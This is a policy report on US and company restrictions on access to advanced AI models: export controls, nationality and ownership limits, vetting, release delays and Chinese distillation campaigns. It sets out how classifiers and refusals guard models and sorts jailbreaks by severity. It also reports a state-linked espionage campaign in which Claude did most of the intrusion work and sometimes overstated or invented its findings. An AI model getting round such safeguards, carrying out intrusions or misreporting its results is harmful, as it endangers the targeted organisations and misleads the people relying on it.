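# US restrictions on access to advanced AI models: the measures, the reasons given and the costs

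## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

Restricting access to an AI model means controlling who may use a model that already exists, or what they may do with it. Developers do this routinely. A company that runs a model on its own computers can turn a customer away or block a request. In 2026 the federal government began to influence these decisions, and in the June case it made one itself by issuing an order. Officials worried mainly that hostile states would use the most capable models and that criminals would use them to break into computers.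 Critics replied that limits slow American companies, keep good tools from the people who defend networks, and give the executive branch a power with few checks.

### Frontier models, weights and hosted access

The disputes concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. That level changes as the field advances, so a fixed line is hard to draw. Regulators have tried using training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, to draw it. This worked tolerably when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because the first stage of training then took 90 to 99 per cent of the total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages and from distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), which the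 rules often don't count. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead uses a test of cyber capability, and models that pass the threshold are "covered frontier models".

Training an AI model produces a set of weights, the numbers that the model has learned. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the weights and the architecture, the design that fixes how those numbers combine, together make up the whole working model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Customers of a hosted model never hold the weights. They have API access, which means that a person or a program sends a prompt over the internet to the developer's or a cloud company's machines, which run the model and send back a reply. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

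The difference between hosted and downloaded models matters most when somebody wants to withdraw access. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 pm and announced the shutdown the same day, though hundreds of millions of people had access to the commercial model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could act that fast because every prompt had to pass through machines that the company or its cloud partners controlled. A downloaded model is stored on the user's own disk and works without any contact with the developer. The developer can remove the file from a website or change the licence terms, but existing copies will keep running. Stolen weights pose the same problem. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, wrote in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that "you can't un-export a capability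 once it has proliferated".

Even a hosted model can't be fully recalled. Customers keep the code the model wrote for them and their knowledge of the software flaws it found, and a rival that has collected enough replies can still use them to train its own model through distillation.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A developer that hosts a model can also keep it available but limit what it will do. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and add checks outside the model. The main checks are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or replies that look harmful. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a version in which a classifier can pause an answer halfway while a larger model reviews the conversation. If the larger model classifies the answer as disallowed, the user never receives it. A flagged conversation can also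 trigger a review of the whole account, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher who asks about similar things.

Blocking only harmful requests is difficult because attack and defence start with the same work. Someone who asks a model to find the flaws in a program may intend to repair them or to exploit them, and the two requests can be worded identically. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 therefore block ambiguous requests, such as a search for vulnerabilities, as well as plainly harmful ones, such as a request for a chain of exploits. They also block a band of probably harmless requests, which the company calls its safety margin. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

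A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, where the answers are unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The company suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and it expects people to find universal ones in time. It wants developing them to take a lot of effort, and it wants to notice them quickly, which is why it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

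No common scale for the severity of jailbreaks existed when the Commerce Department issued its order. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could obtain the technique.

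All of these measures depend on the provider hosting the model, because a person who holds the weights can run it without the classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing.

### Four ways to limit access

A developer or a government can limit access to a hosted model according to users' nationality or location, vet each user, block some uses, or give selected users access first. Policies tend to combine these methods. To see how they differ, suppose a bank in Ohio wants to use a new frontier model to look for flaws in its payment software, and one of its engineers is a Canadian on a work visa. A hospital in Germany wants the model for the same purpose, as does a software firm incorporated in Delaware that belongs to a group in China.

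Restricting access by location excludes different users from restricting it by nationality. Under a location rule, the engineer keeps access because she works in Ohio, and the hospital loses it only if Germany is on the list of excluded countries. Under a nationality rule, such as the June order, the bank keeps access, but the hospital and the engineer lose it, even though the engineer's colleagues may continue using the model. US export rules define a foreign person as an individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, or an entity incorporated outside the United States, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. By that definition, the Chinese-owned firm's Delaware subsidiary is American, though its Chinese staff may be foreign persons.

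A developer can close that gap by checking who owns the customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organisations that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the organisation operates, so the firm in Delaware would lose access without any order from the US government.

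The bank has to do more than block the Canadian engineer's login. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that a nationality limit can extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that sends prompts to the model through the API. If the bank has a code-checking tool that automatically sends every change to the model, the engineer's changes go there too, and she has used the model without ever opening it. The bank has to trace such connections or cut them.

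Vetting means asking for evidence about the particular user. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a programme meant for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who verify their identity meet fewer refusals on security work. Those who also show that they are professional defenders can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled software without the source code. Anthropic was more selective that spring, giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

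Under OpenAI's system, the bank, its engineer and the German hospital could all apply for access. Under Anthropic's, someone had to choose them, and a regional bank is not an obvious early choice. The Chinese-owned firm could prove its identity and still be refused if the developer counts its ownership against it.

A limit on uses gives everyone the model but blocks some requests. For example, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The bank can use Fable 5 to draft reports and write ordinary software, but if the engineer asks for vulnerabilities in the payment system, a classifier blocks the request and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The hospital or a thief would get the same result, because the classifier works on the content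 of the conversation. This kind of limit requires no check of nationality, but it blocks some honest security work, and a jailbreak can defeat it.

A limit on timing looks like the mildest of the four. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, organisations chosen to use a new model before its general release. Two White House offices, those for cyber policy and for science and technology, had requested the restriction, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). By 8 July the White House had cleared a wide release for the next day, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). If the bank is one of the partners, it gets the model about two weeks early, and so does its engineer unless a nationality rule also applies. The hospital and the Chinese-owned firm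 get the model when the two weeks are over, unless some other limit stops the firm. The delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

Developers also impose such delays on themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

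Delaying release is the only effective way to restrict access to an open-weight model. Once the model is out, a developer could ask for a passport before each download, but the first person to pass the check could give the file to anyone.

### Export controls, licences and deemed exports

The June order was an export control, a kind of rule much older than modern AI. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before supplying a technology to certain countries or people, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system for dual-use items, which have both civil and military applications. A company can apply for a licence, but if it can't wait for a decision, the requirement has the same effect as a ban.

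The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) applies the term "export" both to sending an item out of the United States in any manner and to releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a deemed export, and the law treats the information as having gone to the country where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence. Under the Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can be released through a spoken or written exchange, or by letting a foreign person inspect an item if the inspection reveals the technology. Explaining a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign person at a whiteboard could therefore count as a release.

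Ordinarily, the Canadian engineer's employer would rarely need a licence to share technology with her. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an employer needs one if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a licence. The employer can therefore share with her any technology it could send to Canada without a licence. The deemed-export rules would stop applying to her if she obtained a green card, US citizenship or asylum. A person's home country under these rules is not always their country of birth. In the bureau's example, an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as British, even when visiting the United States.

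The June order did not allow for that second condition. It was an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, issued without prior public rulemaking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any foreign person anywhere in the world, Canadians as well as Russians. Under the letter, using the models through the API also counted as a release, a reading that lawyers dispute.

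### Who does what

BIS is one of several bodies involved in these decisions. Many of the duties below come from the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks the order down by agency. After the order was issued, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) shows that the name had changed by November. Some government documents from late 2026 use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

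| Body | Duties |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Runs export controls, handles licence applications and sends is-informed letters |
| CAISI, Commerce Department | Tests frontier models before release, under agreements with developers |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides, by a classified test of cyber capability, which models are covered frontier models |
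| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issues binding cyber-defence directives to civilian federal agencies; helps states, local authorities and infrastructure operators to get defensive tools |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software flaws; helps to design the voluntary review of new models |
| National Cyber Director, White House | Advises on the clearinghouse, the capability threshold and the voluntary review |
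| Justice Department | Prosecutes people who use AI to break into computers or to commit further crimes in the course of a break-in |
| Congress | Passes the laws and budgets under which the agencies work, and oversees them |

### Chips and finished models

The better-known US controls in this field concern chips. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used "is-informed" letters to restrict exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Such controls restrict the means of building and running models rather than the use of a finished model.

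If the Chinese group that owns the Delaware firm cannot buy advanced chips, it has less computing power for training its own models and for running any model, including open-weight ones. It could still send prompts to a model in an American data centre, unless an access limit prevented it, because the model would run on chips in America. If instead the group has the chips but loses API access, it cannot use the American model, though it can still train a rival or download an open-weight one. Chip controls and access limits both affect distillation, because a company needs the API to collect a model's replies and chips, owned or rented, to train its own model on them.

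## What limits did Washington try before 2026?

Before 2026, Washington mostly gathered information about advanced models and restricted the chips needed to build them. Its one serious attempt to control finished models was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private.

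### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It defined "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, so training it to refuse such tasks did not exempt it.

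The order required the Commerce Department to demand reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Developers had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Anyone with a very large computer cluster had to report its location and computing power.

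Commerce needed to identify which developers had to report before their models could be tested, so the order used training compute as a proxy for danger. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The duties also covered any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, but real training would take longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

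When Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to using training compute as the trigger because a model trained with less compute could be more dangerous than one trained with more. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) asked for a trigger based on performance instead. It also warned that questions about who owns and possesses the weights make little sense for an open-source project with contributors everywhere. The Trump administration's later order, with its test of cyber capability, is closer to what ITIF wanted.

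None of these duties limited access. A company that filed its reports could release its model to anyone, and the order gave officials no power to stop it.

The order's provisions on cloud computing came closer to a restriction. Officials feared that foreign hackers would rent American machines to build their tools. The order required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that might be useful in cyberattacks. Providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities and kept records of names, payment details and internet addresses. If a reseller in Dubai had rented capacity from an American provider and sublet it to a Chinese laboratory, Commerce would have learned the laboratory's name and what it was training, but the laboratory could have continued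 unless officials took further action.

Commerce published its proposed cloud rule in January 2024, which also included identity checks for the providers' own foreign customers. Neither that rule nor the reporting rule was final when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and repealed Executive Order 14110 the same day through Executive Order 14148. The idea of identifying foreign cloud customers came partly from an order Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. According to the Congressional Research Service, several other tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's 2023 order, but reporting by developers is now voluntary rather than required.

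### The 2024 report on open-weight models

Biden's order also asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises on communications policy, collected 332 public comments on the question. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks while leaving developers free to publish weights.

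NTIA based its argument on marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a jailbroken closed model, blocking the download prevents little harm. NTIA weighed the marginal risk against the benefits of open weights. They let people with small budgets do research, and they reduce a few large developers' control of the market. They also let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else.

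NTIA did accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The French company Mistral had released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. Closed models usually gain new abilities first, so officials could test them, measure how long open models take to catch up, and act in the interval, restricting access if necessary. NTIA wanted independent or government audits of the strongest closed models for this purpose. The plan works only if officials have enough time in that interval to notice a danger, agree on a response and find the legal power to carry it out. NTIA conceded that evidence of a risk might emerge only after developers had built or released the models in question, which would be too late for an open-weight model that was already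 released.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It would have been the first export control on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule on the grounds that advanced models could help foreign militaries, cyberattackers, makers of weapons of mass destruction and governments that spy on their own people.

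The rule covered chips as well as weights because Chinese companies had been getting round the existing chip controls. They bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover, or rented computing power in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS thought weights would be even easier to divert, since anyone who has copied them can send them anywhere instantly.

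BIS added model weights to its list of controlled items under entry 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and required a licence to send them to any country, with exceptions for trusted recipients. It did not cover use of a model through an API, a distinction that became important in June 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted every model whose weights the developer had published. In its announcement, quoted in the LessWrong essay *The Open Weight Paradox*, it reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". There was also a practical reason, since a licence requirement does little to control a file that anyone can download. For the same reason, BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, measuring power by training compute. If a developer published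 the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less compute would no longer be subject to the licence requirement, even if they exceeded the original threshold.

Even with these exemptions, the rule would have covered the closed models that were ahead of every open one, and those are the weights a rival has most reason to steal. *The Open Weight Paradox* therefore goes too far in arguing that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. But the exemptions did mean that foreign developers could have narrowed an American control by publishing a strong model of their own.

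BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Nearly all advanced chips are made with it. An Indian developer might therefore have needed US permission to send its own model's weights to a customer in Brazil. Gibson Dunn called the provision's scope "breathtaking" and doubted whether foreign developers would hear of it, let alone comply with it.

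The rule sorted the world into three groups, which lawyers called tiers.

| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of controlled closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no restriction | Generally no restriction |
| 2 | Most other countries, including Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the EU | Limited quantities | Allowed from American and other Tier 1 companies if the recipient's facility met security standards; otherwise BIS would normally refuse |
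| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about twenty others | BIS would normally refuse | BIS would normally refuse |

A company's tier depended on where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese group belonged in Tier 3. Tier 2 was the new and contentious part. Between 2025 and 2027, BIS would look favourably on licence applications for each Tier 2 country up to a total equivalent to about 50,000 of the leading chips of the time. A single buyer could get about 1,700 a year without a licence. Data-centre companies that passed a long security review could get more, but BIS set their limits to keep their clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. Large American cloud companies could get general permission to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than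 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country.

For a time the rule looked likely to survive the change of president. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) cites press reports that Biden officials had indicated they consulted Trump's team about it. In late January, Gibson Dunn was still telling companies to prepare because it expected the new administration to keep much of the rule.

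On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the new administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Chip designers and cloud companies had lobbied against the rule for months. They warned that customers kept waiting for American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers, the news site TechRound reported.

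Defenders answered that a narrower rule would not stop diversion, because China could buy through any country the rule left out. They also argued that the caps gave second-tier governments a reason to adopt security standards that Washington wanted. Anthropic publicly supported the rule in April 2025 and asked for tighter limits on purchases without a licence. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that once the rule was gone, no American export control would prevent a company from renting out lawfully acquired chips for AI development in China.

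The Trump administration later accepted part of this argument. In November 2026 it issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents out significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also extends the licence requirement for chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The defenders seem to have been right that controls on shipping chips to China were not enough. Their opponents can point out that the replacement does not rank every country.

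The law was unclear for the eighteen months between the two rules, because Commerce had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule but had not formally repealed it. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, called the situation "really scary" at an industry meeting in June 2025. She said she would advise companies to follow the rule as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

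Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine Commerce's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. GAO decided in May 2026 that the promise was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejected that argument because the announcement released every regulated company from its duties under the Diffusion Rule.

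Commerce repealed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The entry had not yet been repealed when Commerce wrote to Anthropic that June. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce based the letter on other provisions and applied it to the models themselves and access to them.

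### Limits that companies set themselves

While Washington argued over model weights and chips, developers were already refusing customers based on their country. Companies had held models back before, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, but the new limits depended on who the customer was.

OpenAI had never offered its services in China, but many Chinese developers reached its models through intermediaries or by disguising their location. In June 2024 it emailed such users that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. The company said it was taking further steps against traffic from places where it did not support access, but did not explain the timing or name a security threat. Alibaba, Baidu and the Chinese start-up Zhipu quickly offered the affected developers free usage or help with switching to their own models. The block sent some customers to these Chinese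 rivals, and opponents of the Diffusion Rule later warned that chip limits would do the same. Business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service.

In September 2025 Anthropic went further and began excluding firms by ownership, using the 50 per cent threshold described earlier. It too had kept its products out of China, but Chinese companies were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic gave security reasons, arguing that Chinese law can compel firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate, and that Chinese-owned firms could use Claude to build tools for the military or train rival models through distillation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost the company several hundred million dollars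 in revenue.

This ownership test resembles the Diffusion Rule's, which considered where a company and its parent were headquartered. Anthropic applied its test to API access, which the rule had not covered, four months after Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It agreed with NTIA's 2024 advice on open-weight models, but was more enthusiastic about them. It encouraged American developers to publish weights, hoping these would become a worldwide standard, and called the decision whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". It also asked CAISI to work with the companies to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyber risks. The plan did not propose a licence for releasing a model or a nationality test for using one. Its export controls were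 aimed at chips and the equipment that makes them, and it called for stricter enforcement of those controls.

The plan was to increase exports of AI as a whole. Washington would help American companies sell allies complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, so that those countries would not build on Chinese technology. Companies with approved packages would get federal loans, government investment and faster licensing, according to Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works*, published in October 2025. Axios listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of the models in such a package. Eight months later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national, including citizens of those allies, access to its two newest Claude models.

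## What do officials fear from hostile states?

American officials worry that a hostile state could use an American model against the United States, that its companies could copy the model by distillation (training their own model on its answers), and that its spies could steal the weights. China is the main suspect in each case. The three dangers need different remedies. A developer that finds hackers among its customers can close their accounts. Closing accounts also slows companies that are copying the model, but they keep the answers they have already collected. Closing accounts does not stop spies from stealing the weights from the developer's servers, because they don't need an account to do that.

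### Using a model against the United States

The best-known case of hostile use became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected that September and attributed "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. In the ten days after detecting the operation, Anthropic closed the group's accounts, notified affected organisations and passed what it knew to the authorities.

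There were few break-ins, but they caused alarm because Claude had done so much of the work. Anthropic put the model's share at 80 to 90 per cent, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as choosing the targets and approving which data to steal. In a longer account of the case, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results.

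Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help other defenders look for the same intruders. Without them, outsiders also had little way to check that the hackers were Chinese. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the operation was closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she said hackers could have worked about as efficiently with existing tools. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that the model made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands of requests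 overall, often several per second.

Others suspected a political motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Democratic Senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun meant that Anthropic stood to gain from rules that would burden its competitors. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking.

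The exact percentage matters less than the dispute over it suggests. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought Anthropic had probably overstated the model's autonomy, but he still expected such tools to make spying easier for less skilled groups. Some of the doubters also argued that AI agents could not yet carry out long tasks without human help, but that objection has become much less convincing. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations described, and some of the people behind them were working alone. However, only Anthropic holds the evidence for this account, and it can see only what people do with Claude.

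The same report describes hackers whom Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. The hackers targeted more than twenty organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in makers of military drones. Some targets were connected with US foreign policy. The hackers used AI at every stage, including to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

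Hostile use can also be hard to recognise. Anthropic examined thirty days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. The company described several biology projects in detail but did not claim that the scientists intended harm. An effective ban on all users from those states would have blocked the harmless projects along with the worrying ones, but in several of the biology cases, the users had already got round Anthropic's ban on customers in their country.

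Within the government, the Commerce Department has acted most forcefully on this fear. It cited the risk of foreign military-intelligence use in the June letter that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking on either model. The hackers in its September report used the older or weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the letter did not cover. The known cases of state spying with Claude are therefore evidence for watching customers closely on every capable model, but only indirect evidence for cutting off the two newest. The lack of hacking found on Fable and Mythos does not prove they were safe to leave open, since both were new and had stronger protections against misuse in hacking.

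### Copying a model through distillation

A company can distil a model without seeing its weights. It gathers a large set of questions or tasks and sends them to a strong model, known as the teacher. It discards the bad answers and turns the rest into training examples. Then it trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. If the student is still weak at something, such as writing software, the company can collect more examples of that kind from the teacher.

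Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described such a project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the case, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies that are short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and use it in training repeatedly.

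Many models work through a problem in writing before they reply. Answers that include the teacher model's reasoning are the most valuable, because a student model learns more from those steps than from the final answer alone. American developers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and Chinese companies put a good deal of effort into extracting it.

Distillation is legal and common, and American companies use it too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, but those restrictions are terms of service, not laws. American officials object to secret copying on a very large scale, often through accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment cards. Much of the traffic passes through resellers known as "transfer stations", which disguise where requests come from.

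Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the accusation formally on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six companies had made millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, and called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data taken from American models.

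Anthropic published its own figures two days later. It had found campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February, including five of the six in the government's advisory. The table gives its counts for the companies with the clearest totals. Zhipu is the Chinese name of Z.AI.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
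| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they make DeepSeek's campaign look smaller than it was. It averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

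Anthropic competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. But its figures are specific, and they fit the agencies' claim that the copying was organised and very large. The advisory is weaker on some details. It says DeepSeek copied American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But those two American models came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek had released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong.

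The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had denied building K3 by distillation in July and credited its own innovations. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus models but not Fable.

Copying also worries officials for reasons beyond trade, because a student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. A company can therefore gain some of Claude's abilities without its refusals. Anthropic found in experiments that a student could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. If so, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to prevent a dangerous copy, though it can still help. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards hindered it, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's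 model. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

Chinese military researchers have used the output of American models to train their own. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries another Reuters review, of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one case, a cyberwarfare unit of the People's Liberation Army wanted help with sensitive source code but could not use a foreign model on classified networks. It had GPT-3.5 summarise some code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside the military's own systems. Researchers at a university with close ties to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to make training data for a system that monitors social media. These papers are good evidence of military interest in American models. But GPT-3.5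 dates from 2022 and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model, so limits on the newest frontier models would not have prevented either project.

The copying and the military use sometimes overlap. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but their data was going to an American company. One of them was probably connected with the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Another was working with data from a Russian agency tied to the defence ministry.

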